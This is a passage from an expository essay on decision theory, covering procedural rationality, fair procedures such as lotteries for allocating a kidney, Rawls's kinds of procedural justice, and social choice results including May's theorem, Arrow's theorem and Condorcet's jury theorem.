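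People seem to turn to more describable procedures when choices become complex, at least when they face many similar choices in a row. Arrieta and Nielsen point out that such a series gave their participants more reason to develop a procedure than a mix of easy and hard choices would have. The researchers could not identify most of the procedures people used. Simple ones, such as always taking the lottery with the higher expected value, did not account for the increase in describability.

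A procedure can be easy to describe and still be bad, as "always take the lottery on the left" is. Arrieta and Nielsen looked at people whose five choices the guesser got entirely right. When the same pair of lotteries came up again, 26% of them chose inconsistently at least once, compared with 43% of the others. They were also less likely to pick a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative (20% against 38%). But careful people may be more likely both to follow procedures and to avoid mistakes, and Arrieta and Nielsen do not claim that the procedures caused these differences. Part of the second gap may also come from the measure, because guessers will tend to pick the better lottery and so will guess wrong about anyone who overlooked it. In the whole sample, any procedures people adopted did not make up for the difficulty of additional outcomes, as the share who picked a plainly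 worse lottery rose from 19% with two outcomes to 48% with ten.

People also have to be able to carry out a procedure. In *Procedural Decision-Making in Response to Complexity*, Arrieta and Nielsen (2025) planned to have 2,000 new participants apply the written descriptions to simple and complex lotteries. A later registration under the same title (2025) reports that participants were significantly less consistent with the complex lotteries. However, the writers had described how they chose between the simpler lotteries, so the descriptions may have failed because people applied them to a new kind of problem. Arrieta and Nielsen have designed another experiment to test this explanation.

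*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) measured how well a few one-sentence rules fit people's choices in three sets of lottery data. In the largest set, with 686 people, most people's choices fitted a few rules better than standard utility models would predict. Most of this extra fit came from two rules: comparing the payoffs that differ most and comparing the most likely payoffs. But the extra fit was small, averaging 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it almost vanished in one of the other sets. A rule can also fit someone's choices without being the rule they used.

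### Deciding how to decide

A satisficer has to pick an aspiration level, and someone who compares procedures has to pick a way to compare them. If a person needs a procedure to choose each procedure, deliberation can never begin. This regress is a problem for the view that rational people use the best procedure after allowing for the time and effort of thinking, because working out which procedure is best also takes time and effort.

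One reply is that a procedure can be good even if the person using it never chose it. Lind may read the trials out of a habit learned in medical school. An evaluator can ask whether the habit is good even if Lind never compared it with others. As Baron points out about expected utility theory, a standard for evaluating decisions need not be a procedure that people follow when deciding.

The stakes also tend to shrink at each step. A piano seller who knows that the right aspiration level is between 0.6 and 0.9 will lose at most $50 on average by picking the wrong level within that range. Finding the exact level therefore can't be worth $60 of effort, and deciding how much effort to spend on it is worth hardly any. This reply is weaker when the decider has no idea what the stakes are. For example, a seller who knows nothing about pianos could not be sure of that range.

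*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) discusses evidence that people facing a computationally hard choice do not decide in advance how hard to think about it. Early brain signals also do not correlate with the problem's difficulty. People may discover the difficulty by working on the problem and then adjust, as Simon's chess players did when they revised their aspirations for a position.

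Because of the regress, nobody can start from nothing and work out which procedure is best once the time and effort of deciding are counted. Everyone relies at some point on a procedure that they haven't justified by another. But some procedures can still be better than others, and we can criticize a person who keeps using one that fails repeatedly.

### Whether a procedure is good only because of its results

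Accepting 0.8 is a good rule because it nets more on average than other rules. Someone might object that judging the process is then just an indirect way of judging results.

For the piano seller, that is largely true. But the rule is good because of the results we would expect over many sales, which can differ from the result of a single sale. The seller who missed the offer of 0.95 used the best rule and still got a disappointing result. Judging a rule by its expected results is therefore different from outcome bias, even if only results ultimately matter.

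The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argue in *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020) that we cannot explain procedural rationality in terms of substantive rationality. One proposal they reject is that a decision process is rational whenever it produces a rational choice. They imagine an investor called Frank, whose evidence favors buying shares in a certain company, but who buys them only because mysterious voices in his head guide him to. They also reject the proposal that a process is rational whenever it would be rational to decide to use it. Here they borrow a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. If you could make yourself temporarily mad, it would be rational to do it because his threats would no longer work, but your thinking while mad would still be irrational.

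These examples leave open some explanations in terms of results. Frank's process may be bad because people who obey voices in their heads usually invest badly, and madness may be a bad way to think because it helps only in very unusual situations. Thorstad and Mogensen conjecture that other explanations of this kind fail too, but they don't argue for this in detail.

The issue is harder to avoid when nobody can foresee the results. Thorstad and Mogensen start from the claim that, for most choices, most of the expected value lies in effects on the distant future. Getting up early might make someone more productive and so slightly change the course of history. But we rarely know whether such effects will be good or bad, or how large. Philosophers call this cluelessness. It could leave people with no rational way to decide when to get up, or require an absurd amount of thought about it.

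Thorstad and Mogensen reject several solutions. Gathering evidence takes more effort and is itself an act with unknown long-run effects. If the decision maker assigns exact probabilities, the answer depends on whether the chance of averting a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁴, and nobody can judge which is right. If the decision maker uses a set of probabilities instead, some decision rules permit nearly every act and others permit nearly none.

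One proposal is to ask how people should decide instead of what they should do. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather extensive evidence and model the long-run effects of different projects in detail. Someone with $500 should let a better-equipped organisation decide, or do a quicker version of the same analysis. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should choose quickly and consider only the near future.

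One argument for the simpler procedures is that small stakes don't repay much effort. Another is that extra information can make predictions worse. Statisticians divide the expected error of a predictive model into three parts:

expected predictive error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to give predictions that are systematically too high or too low. Variance is how much its predictions change when we fit it to different data. Suppose we want to predict how many miles a car will last, and we already know the make and model. Adding the driver's weight will hardly reduce the bias, but it will increase the variance by making it easier to fit accidental patterns in the data. The predictions are therefore likely to get worse.

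Both arguments still depend on results. Researchers know that simple rules can predict the winners of tennis matches because they can compare the predictions with the scores. But nobody has observed the long-run effects of getting up early, as Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge. If those effects are most of what matters, we can't know that ignoring them leads to better choices, or that the effort we save is worth more than what we lose. Their verdicts about the three cases are plausible, but are based mostly on our intuitions about sensible deliberation.

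### When a good rule visibly fails

In 2008, the game theorist Robert Aumann distinguished act-rationality from rule-rationality. Act-rational people choose the best act in each situation. Rule-rational people follow rules that do best on average across many apparently similar situations, even though the rules sometimes lead to the wrong act. Aumann used the distinction to explain how people who generally act sensibly can make choices that look irrational.

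Simon describes an experiment in which researchers show people a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of one and 30% of the other, and pay them for predicting the next symbol. Someone who always predicts the common symbol will be right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead and predict the common symbol about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. People may look for a pattern here because doing so is a good rule in most of life, where events often do follow one.

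Explaining the mistake does not excuse someone who knows that the sequence is random. Similarly, if the piano seller has an offer of 0.81 and a dealer promises to pay 0.95 tomorrow, it would be foolish to accept 0.81 because it meets the aspiration level, however well the rule does on average. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the same complaint about rule utilitarianism, the theory that we should follow whichever rules would do the most good. He called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would clearly be better.

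A defender of rules can reply that the seller has misapplied this one. The figure of 0.8 was for a seller who knows nothing about the next offer except the odds. It was based on the principle of stopping when another offer is worth less than it costs, and by that principle the seller should wait for the dealer. But we could revise the rule in the same way for every awkward case, until it meant only that people should do whatever is best each time.

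The best reason not to go that far is that people are bad at recognizing exceptions. In the prediction experiment, people who guess the rarer symbol depart from the best rule because they think this case is different. Someone who has given up gambling has even more reason to distrust apparent exceptions, because the arguments for betting just this once will be most persuasive when the temptation is strongest. A rule that allowed exceptions for good reasons would be useless to that person. The piano seller can phone the dealer and ask for the promise in writing, and should wait if the dealer provides it. A seller who only has a feeling that tomorrow's buyer will be generous should take the 0.81.

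## Fair procedures, and whether fairness is part of the outcome

We can tell what a good price for a piano is without knowing how the seller decides which offer to accept. When several people have claims on the same thing, there may be no way to tell what a fair outcome is apart from the procedure that produced it. The philosopher John Rawls sorted fair procedures by whether an independent standard for the outcome exists and, if so, whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

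### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates perfect procedural justice with a cake that several people want to share, assuming that equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. If he cuts a cake for three people into pieces of 40%, 35% and 25%, the others will leave him with 25%. If he cuts it equally, he gets a third, the most he can secure. The procedure is perfect because we know which division is fair before choosing the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce that division as long as the cutter wants a big piece and can cut equally. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

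A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this. A fair trial that follows every rule may still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls that a miscarriage of justice even though nobody is at fault.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure. Rawls's example is fair gambling. Suppose three friends start with $20 each and make a series of voluntary bets, with no cheating and an average gain of zero, until one friend has all $60. That distribution is fair, or at least not unfair, only because it came from fair bets, and any other division of the $60 would have been fair if the bets had led to it.

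| Case | Is there an independent standard of the right result? | Is a procedure sure to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a cake | Yes, equal shares | Yes |
| Criminal trial | Yes, conviction of the guilty only | No |
| Fair gambling | No | There is no standard to meet |

A machine that cut the cake into equal pieces would do as well as the cutter, since only the pieces matter. Nothing can replace the bets in the same way. If one friend steals the others' money, he also has $60, but he can't defend himself by saying he might have won it. Rawls observes that this defence would justify almost any distribution, because almost any could have come from fair bets. In cases of pure procedural justice, then, people actually have to carry out the procedure.

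Following a procedure doesn't establish that it was fair, though. Rawls has to stipulate that the friends bet freely and under fair conditions, and a loser who was drunk or desperate could dispute that. He also wants to treat income distribution as a matter of pure procedural justice, but only within a certain range and only if the constitution and the main economic institutions are just. The advantage is that nobody would have to track who has what or check whether each transaction was just in itself.

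Utilitarians classify the same institutions differently. They think the best distribution is the one that produces the greatest net satisfaction, which gives them a standard for judging outcomes that is independent of the procedure. Rawls therefore says that, for them, society's institutions are an example of imperfect procedural justice. So whether a fair procedure can settle what is just depends partly on one's theory of justice.

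### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. There is no independent reason to favor either patient, so this looks like a case for pure procedural justice. Someone should toss a coin, and whoever wins will get the kidney fairly.

The best-known argument for utilitarianism from decision theory gives no weight to fair procedures. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities) whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he derived that social welfare is a weighted sum of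 individual utilities. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and we weight them equally, giving it to Ana yields 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing a coin yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the hospital has no reason to prefer the toss.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). His example works like this:

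| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ana | Ana gets it | Ana gets it |
| Toss for it | Ana gets it | Ben gets it |

These two policies differ only if the coin lands tails, when Ana gets the kidney under one and Ben gets it under the other. The hospital is indifferent between those outcomes, because the claims are equal. Under the independence axiom, it must therefore be indifferent between the policies. If A stands for Ana getting the kidney, B for Ben getting it, and ~ for indifference, the step is

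if A ~ B, then ½A + ½A ~ ½A + ½B.

The left-hand side of the conclusion is just A, giving the kidney to Ana, and the right-hand side is the coin toss. The argument would work equally well with any odds, such as a lottery that gave Ben a 1% chance.

Many people nevertheless prefer the toss because they think Ben should have had a chance, even though they don't think it would be better for him to have the kidney than for Ana to have it. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but rejected it for society, because an individual can reasonably care only about how things end up, while society also has an interest in how people make the choice.

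A defender of Harsanyi can reply that tossing a coin has practical advantages, which a utilitarian can count like any other consequences. It protects Ben from a doctor who likes Ana better, and it makes him less likely to resent the result. To test whether the toss matters in itself, we have to suppose that the doctor has no bias and that Ben will never learn how the doctor chose. Some people will then have no objection if the doctor simply gives Ana the kidney, but those who still object need to explain what the doctor owed Ben.

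### What a lottery gives the loser

John Broome gave one explanation in his article *Fairness* (1990). He separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A claim is a reason that we owe to that person. Broome imagines that someone has to go on a mission that will probably be fatal, and one candidate would do it best. Her talent is a reason to send her, but it does not weaken her claim to be spared, which is as strong as anyone else's. Sending her may still be right, but it will be unfair to her.

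According to Broome, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. For Ana and Ben this would mean half a kidney each, which is useless. Throwing the kidney away would treat their claims equally but leave both unsatisfied. Giving it to Ana would satisfy her claim completely and Ben's not at all. A coin toss also leaves one of them without a kidney, but it gives each an equal chance of getting one, which Broome counts as partly satisfying their claims. The toss is therefore fairer than simply giving the kidney to Ana, but less fair than an equal division would be if it were possible.

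The theory also covers unequal claims. If Ana's claim to a kidney is only slightly stronger than Ben's, giving it to her outright leaves Ben with nothing, even though his claim is nearly as strong. A lottery that gives Ana a 55% chance would be more proportionate to their claims. But if Ana will die without the kidney and Ben will only be tired, the good of saving Ana can outweigh any unfairness to Ben.

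It is less clear that a chance satisfies a claim at all. After losing the toss, Ben has exactly what he would have had if nobody had tossed the coin. Suppose another kidney arrives the next day, and Ben and a new patient, Carla, need it equally. If his chance at the first kidney had partly satisfied Ben's claim, Carla's claim should now be stronger than his, which hardly anyone would accept. Broome could answer that the chance counts only towards the fair distribution of the first kidney, but then it looks less like a share of what Ben was owed and more like a way of respecting him.

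The political theorist Peter Stone argues instead that lotteries are valuable because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. When the good reasons don't settle a choice, any other reason for choosing, such as the doctor's fondness for Ana, is a bad one, and tossing a coin excludes it. This explains why we use lotteries where we suspect favoritism, but not why anyone would still object to an impartial doctor's choice. People who do object need something like Broome's view.

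### Describing the toss as part of the outcome

Diamond's example violates independence only if the two policies have the same outcome when the coin lands heads. Ana gets the kidney either way, but under one policy she wins it in a fair toss, and under the other the doctor gives it to her and Ben never has a chance. If these are different outcomes, the policies differ on heads as well as tails, and independence does not require the hospital to be indifferent.

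The usual terms for this idea come from the economist Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A culmination outcome is the final result without regard to how it came about. A comprehensive outcome includes the process, such as who chose and what else they could have chosen. Sen's example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it herself. The culmination outcome is the same in both cases, since she sits in the best chair. Her preferences therefore seem to change if we look only at where she sits, but they are stable once we include how she got the chair.

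The hospital can do the same with its own scale. Suppose it counts a transplant as 1, no matter who receives it, and deducts 0.2 if the other patient had no chance. Giving the kidney to Ana then scores 0.8 and tossing a coin for it scores 1, so a hospital that maximises expected utility will toss the coin.

Whether Harsanyi's sum also still works depends on whether the 0.2 is a loss to Ben. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome holds that unfair treatment is bad for the person who suffers it. If so, the doctor's choice gives Ana 1 and Ben −0.2, and the sum of their utilities correctly favors the toss. If unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone, the sum leaves it out. The second view may seem more natural if Ben never finds out, but people can also be worse off because of things they never learn about, such as a friend's betrayal.

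Including the process in the outcome also gives people a reason to accept the result of a fair procedure. In an example by the economist Mark Machina (1989), a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The coin lands heads, so her daughter wins. Her son points out that she could toss again, and that she has just said she prefers tossing to giving his sister the treat outright. If she ranks only final results and their chances, she has no answer, and she will have the same problem after every toss. Machina thinks she should reply that her son has had his chance. She can say this if she distinguishes a treat given after a fair toss from one given without a toss, because a second toss would not make the decision any fairer.

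### Whether the axioms still rule anything out

This solution may be too easy. If an evaluator lets people make any preference consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail, no one can violate the axioms or be criticized for inconsistency. Someone with Allais's preferences can say that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than getting nothing when there was no sure gain to turn down. The two lotteries then no longer have the same outcomes on the tickets we compare when applying independence. The driver who went round in circles can distinguish owning car A after turning down B from owning car A after turning down C, so the preferences no longer form a cycle.

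The philosopher and economist Martin Sandbu criticized and refined Sen's approach in *Valuing Processes* (2007). Any version of the approach has to limit what goes into the description of an outcome. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Most people think it is reasonable to care whether Ben had a chance, so by this standard the toss and the doctor's choice have different outcomes. A driver who can't say why turning down B should make A worth less is still inconsistent. Allais's case remains disputed because people disagree about whether it is reasonable to feel worse about getting nothing when a sure gain was on offer.

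Under this proposal, we can again use the axioms to criticize people's preferences, but only after deciding which differences are reasonable to care about. Independence therefore can't settle whether the hospital should toss a coin. If Ben's chance matters, the description of the outcome should include it and the axiom doesn't rule out the toss; otherwise, there was no good reason to prefer the toss.

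Once the hospital has fixed its description, however, the axioms do constrain it. Suppose it values a fair chance at 0.2, on a scale where a transplant is worth 1. It should then toss the coin only if the loss from delay and trouble is less than 0.2. If it tosses when the loss is 0.3 and refuses in a similar case when the loss is 0.1, it must identify another difference between the cases or admit a mistake. The axioms can't establish whether 0.2 is the right figure, but they do rule out changing it for convenience.

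Counting fairness as part of the outcome also creates a technical problem for expected utility theory. The usual proofs assume that people can rank every lottery over the possible outcomes, including lotteries that yield one outcome for certain. If "Ana gets the kidney by winning a fair toss" is an outcome, people must be able to rank a lottery that yields it for certain. But that lottery is impossible, because a toss Ana was certain to win wasn't fair. Anyone who counts fairness as part of the outcome therefore has to find another proof or explain how people can rank impossible lotteries. Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods*.

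### Equal chances and equal results

People who care about fairness may want equal chances, equal results or both. To see the difference, suppose the hospital has one dose of a drug instead of the kidney. It can also trade the dose for a coin toss that brings two doses on heads and none on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ana | Ana only | Ana only |
| Toss for the dose | Ana only | Ben only |
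| Gamble on the shipment | Both | Neither |

On average, each policy treats one patient. If we look only at each patient's chances (an ex ante evaluation), the toss and the gamble are equally good, since Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of treatment under both, and giving the dose to Ana is worse. If we look only at who ends up with what (an ex post evaluation), giving the dose to Ana is as good as tossing for it, since one patient goes without in either case. The gamble always leaves the two patients equal, although half the time neither is treated.

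Someone who thinks the toss is fairer than the gift, and the gamble fairer than the toss, has to care about both chances and results. The economist Kota Saito (2013) proposed a model that combines the two. It takes a weighted average of two parts, one measuring inequality in people's average payoffs and the other measuring inequality in each final result, but it doesn't specify the weights.

The distinction also matters when people disagree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) compare two ways for society to respect unanimous preferences. An ex ante criterion respects unanimous preferences over prospects, which depend on what each person believes will happen. An ex post criterion respects unanimous preferences over final outcomes and adds a principle for how society should deal with uncertainty. They explain that society can adopt both criteria under risk, where the probabilities are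 given, but not under uncertainty, where people may hold different beliefs. This is essentially why Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk to uncertainty.

An example by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler shows how the criteria can conflict. Two men want to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. Suppose each puts his own chances at 80%, and winning is worth 1 to him and losing −3, compared with 0 for going home. Each then expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so both prefer the duel and the ex ante criterion supports it. But one man will win and the other will lose, so the total will be 1 − 3 = −2 whoever wins, and an observer who adds up the results will oppose the duel. The men agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight.

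### Experiments with lotteries

Thought experiments can't show how many people care about fair chances. To find out, researchers have to change the procedure while keeping the results the same, because a fair procedure often also leads to more equal results.

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied games in which one player could accept or reject a proposal. In one game, both players gained from reaching an agreement, but they preferred different agreements. When the researchers added either an even-handed allocation or an even-handed lottery to the possible proposals, the patterns of acceptance and rejection were similar in both cases. People accepted a fair lottery as a substitute for a fair division, even though the lottery's result was bound to favor one of them.

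In another game, a random draw selected the offer. Bolton and colleagues found that people accepted an unequal result more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. A dislike of inequality can't explain this difference, because the unequal payment was the same whichever draw produced it. Anger at a greedy opponent can't explain it either, because no opponent picked the offer. None of the models of fairness and reciprocity available at the time fitted the results.

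People who have money to share also seem to care about both chances and results. In *Dictating the Risk* (2013), J. Michelle Brock, Andreas Lange and Erkut Ozbay studied how much people gave a stranger when the payoffs were uncertain. Neither comparing average payoffs nor comparing final payoffs could explain what people gave. This fits a mixed view like Saito's better than a view based on only one of these comparisons.

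People who prefer fair procedures may not use them. Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, ran an experiment with 876 people, most of them undergraduates, in groups of three. In some groups, one member had to give €8 to one of the other two and €2 to the other. Nobody had earned the money, but the allocator could see how the two recipients had answered five political questions, on subjects such as refugees and nuclear energy. The recipients could then pay a small amount to raise or lower the allocator's earnings. In other groups, a random draw assigned the payments.

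In 28 of the 40 groups where the allocator chose freely, one recipient had more answers in common with the allocator. The allocator gave that recipient the €8 in 25 of those 28 groups. The allocators then rated the fairness of the outcome and of the process from 1 to 7.

| Allocators' mean rating | Allocator chose | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 2.43 | 2.84 |
| Fairness of the process | 2.45 | 4.03 |

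Everyone faced the same unequal payments, and allocators found the outcome about equally unfair in both conditions. But they rated the process 1.58 points higher when a random draw made the decision. These ratings are good evidence that people judge process and outcome separately, and they also show that allocators thought poorly of their own method. In a later questionnaire, allocators said that the political answers had influenced them but that they hadn't meant to favor anyone. Even the random draw scored only about the middle of the scale, so a fair process did not fully satisfy people.

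Schmidt and Trautmann then tried several ways to reduce favoritism without forbidding it. Showing everyone's political answers to the whole group did not help. In 30 of the 32 groups where one recipient was more similar to the allocator, that recipient got the €8, and 89% of recipients correctly predicted whom the allocator would be likely to favor. Letting allocators use a lottery worked much better. When they could privately set each recipient's chance of getting the €8, even odds were the most common choice. When they could publicly hand the decision to a fair random device, a majority did so if it was free, and a substantial share did so even if they had to pay.

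Some of this may have been for show. Allocators in another condition could choose not to see the political answers. Only 6 of 48 did so when the recipients wouldn't know, but 23 of 44 did so when the recipients would. Since the recipients could reward or punish them, allocators had a reason to look fair. The private lottery is harder to explain this way, because the recipients never learned the odds, so an allocator could have secretly given a political ally a 100% chance. Perhaps many people are willing to be fair when given an easy way to do it, but will not turn down information they are curious about.

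The results also give some support to Stone's account of lotteries. The allocators already knew that the recipients had equal claims. They needed a coin because, without one, they decided nearly every case for a reason that they themselves considered unfair. A hospital that trusts its doctors to pick impartially between Ana and Ben should consider that they might do the same, although doctors allocating a kidney may be more careful than students dividing €10.

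These experiments mostly tested lotteries with even odds. *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness*, an experiment registered in 2025, was designed to test whether people see a biased lottery as fair if all the participants have agreed to it. Rawls also required his gamblers to bet voluntarily, but he required fair background conditions too. Ben might agree to a lottery that gives him a 30% chance of the kidney because the alternative is no chance at all, and his agreement would not show that 30% was a fair chance.

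## Procedures for deciding as a group

A coin toss treats Ana and Ben equally, but its result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Most groups want their members' views to affect their decisions, so they need a rule for combining those views. Social choice theory is the study of such rules.

An aggregation rule assigns a decision to every possible combination of members' votes. Three people voting between options A and B can vote in eight different ways. If the group can choose A, choose B or declare a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. One meeting reveals little about which rule a group is using. Suppose the chair and one other member vote for A, the third member votes for B, and the committee chooses A. The committee may be following the majority, or the chair may decide everything. Those two rules give different results in only two of the eight cases, when both of the other members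 oppose the chair. To evaluate the committee's rule, we have to ask what would happen in those two cases.

In *Social Choice Theory*, List notes that the standard definition identifies a rule with its results for all possible votes, not with a set of instructions. A committee that argues for a week before voting therefore uses the same rule as one that votes at once, if both follow the majority. Social choice theory in this form evaluates only the last step of a decision process, not how the members framed the question or what they learned beforehand.

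### Majority rule between two options

*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every combination of votes | A rule that covers only unanimous votes |
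| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members trade votes | The chair decides |
| Neutrality | If everyone switches sides, the result switches too | A needs two-thirds of the votes, and otherwise B wins |
| Positive responsiveness | Extra votes for an option never hurt it, and they break a tie in its favor | Neither option wins without two-thirds of the votes |

An example with three voters shows why the theorem is true. Suppose A has one vote and B has two, but A wins or ties. If one of B's supporters switches to A, positive responsiveness requires A to win. But B now has one vote and A has two, which is the original situation with the options swapped. Neutrality and anonymity therefore require B to win or tie, as A did before. B can't do either if A wins, so an option with one vote out of three must lose.

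None of the four conditions depends on whether the group chooses well, so someone who accepts them can defend majority rule even when the majority has made a mistake. But the conditions are not always desirable. As List points out, a jury may have good reason to violate neutrality by making it harder to convict than to acquit, because the law presumes defendants innocent. Anonymity is also questionable when a decision would put two members out of work and slightly shorten the other three members' commute, since majority rule lets the three outvote the two.

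Another argument for majority rule, the Rae-Taylor theorem, is based on its results. Suppose each voter gets 1 if the group's decision matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't, and each is equally likely to favor either option. In a group of three, majority rule gives everyone a 75% chance of getting their way, since a voter loses only if both of the others disagree. If the chair decides, the chair always gets their way and the others do so half the time, for an average of 67%. No rule has a higher average than majority rule. This argument assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so it doesn't apply to the vote about jobs and commutes.

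### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority rule has problems when there are more than two options. Suppose a hospital committee has three ways to spend a donation, and its members rank them as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each member's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the driver who kept trading cars. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

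The committee could vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner, although every vote follows the majority.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form. Unrestricted domain means the rule can handle any combination of coherent rankings. Social ordering means the rule always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle. Weak Pareto means that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. Non-dictatorship means no single member's strict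 preferences always become the group's. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options.

Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering. The Borda count, another rule, always produces an ordering but fails independence. With three options, each member gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. In the table above, every option gets 3 points. Now suppose the members change their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA. Member 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. But A now has 2 points and C has 3, so the group has gone from a tie between them to preferring C, only because the members moved B.

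Each condition of Arrow's theorem is open to question, so the political scientist William Riker went too far when he concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. A committee, for example, may not need a rule that can handle every combination of rankings. Suppose three members are deciding how much to spend, and their ideal amounts are $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000. If each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority voting can't produce a cycle, and $20,000 will beat every other amount. The economist Duncan Black studied preferences with this kind of structure.

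Arrow's rules also use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to compare how strongly different people prefer something. Amartya Sen argued that such comparisons may be justified when we are judging people's welfare and not just counting votes. Harsanyi's sum of utilities requires such comparisons. If member 3 badly needs C and the others hardly care, a rule that uses this information can choose C without contradiction.

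James Buchanan, another economist, objected to requiring a group's preferences to be transitive. Transitivity may be a requirement of rationality for one person, but a group isn't a person and may not need consistent preferences. Arrow later argued instead that transitivity keeps the result from depending on the order in which the group compares the options. This is a better defence, because the members have reason to complain if the chair can pick the winner by rearranging the agenda. Relaxing the condition slightly doesn't help much. If we require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive and keep Arrow's other conditions, every rule gives each member of some set a veto and lets the set impose whatever all its members strictly prefer.

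Every rule violates at least one condition, so an evaluator who finds a violation still has to compare the rule with the alternatives and ask how often the problem arises in practice. *Five to Four*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, applies this scrutiny to people who want courts to overrule elected majorities. If they object that majority voting can be incoherent, the objection also bears on appellate courts, where judges decide by majority vote.

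### When a majority is likely to be right

So far, the members may have been voting about what they want. When they are voting about a fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, we can also evaluate a rule by how often it leads to the right answer. Condorcet proved that majority voting does well under certain conditions. Suppose three people vote independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

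0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The group is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of its members. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. If the votes are independent and every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to be right than a smaller one. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

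| Number of voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 63.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | About 84% | About 2% |

When voters do worse than chance, as in the last column, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. If voters do exactly as well as a coin toss, adding more of them makes no difference.

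Votes are also rarely independent. If two of the three voters copy the third, the group is right only 70% of the time. Secret voting prevents copying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can still be correlated if they have a common cause, such as a witness all the jurors heard.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in 20%. Each juror is right 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, or 70% overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). A majority vote of three jurors is right 89.6% of the time when the evidence is sound and 21.6% of the time when it is misleading, or 76% overall. A very large jury would almost always be right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy would level off at about 80% instead of approaching 100%.

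This example also shows a deeper problem with the theorem. If we hold the evidence fixed, the jurors' votes may be independent, but the jurors are no better than chance when that evidence is misleading. If we average over all kinds of evidence, the jurors are better than chance, but their votes are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Condorcet's two assumptions are almost never justified together. It defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable, and rejects the idea that very large ones are infallible.

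Voters may also have a reason to vote against their own judgment. Suppose a jury convicts only if all 12 jurors vote guilty. A juror's vote makes a difference only when the other 11 vote guilty, so a juror with doubts may decide that the other 11 judgments outweigh those doubts. If several jurors think this way, the jury may convict someone whom many of them would have acquitted on their own judgment.

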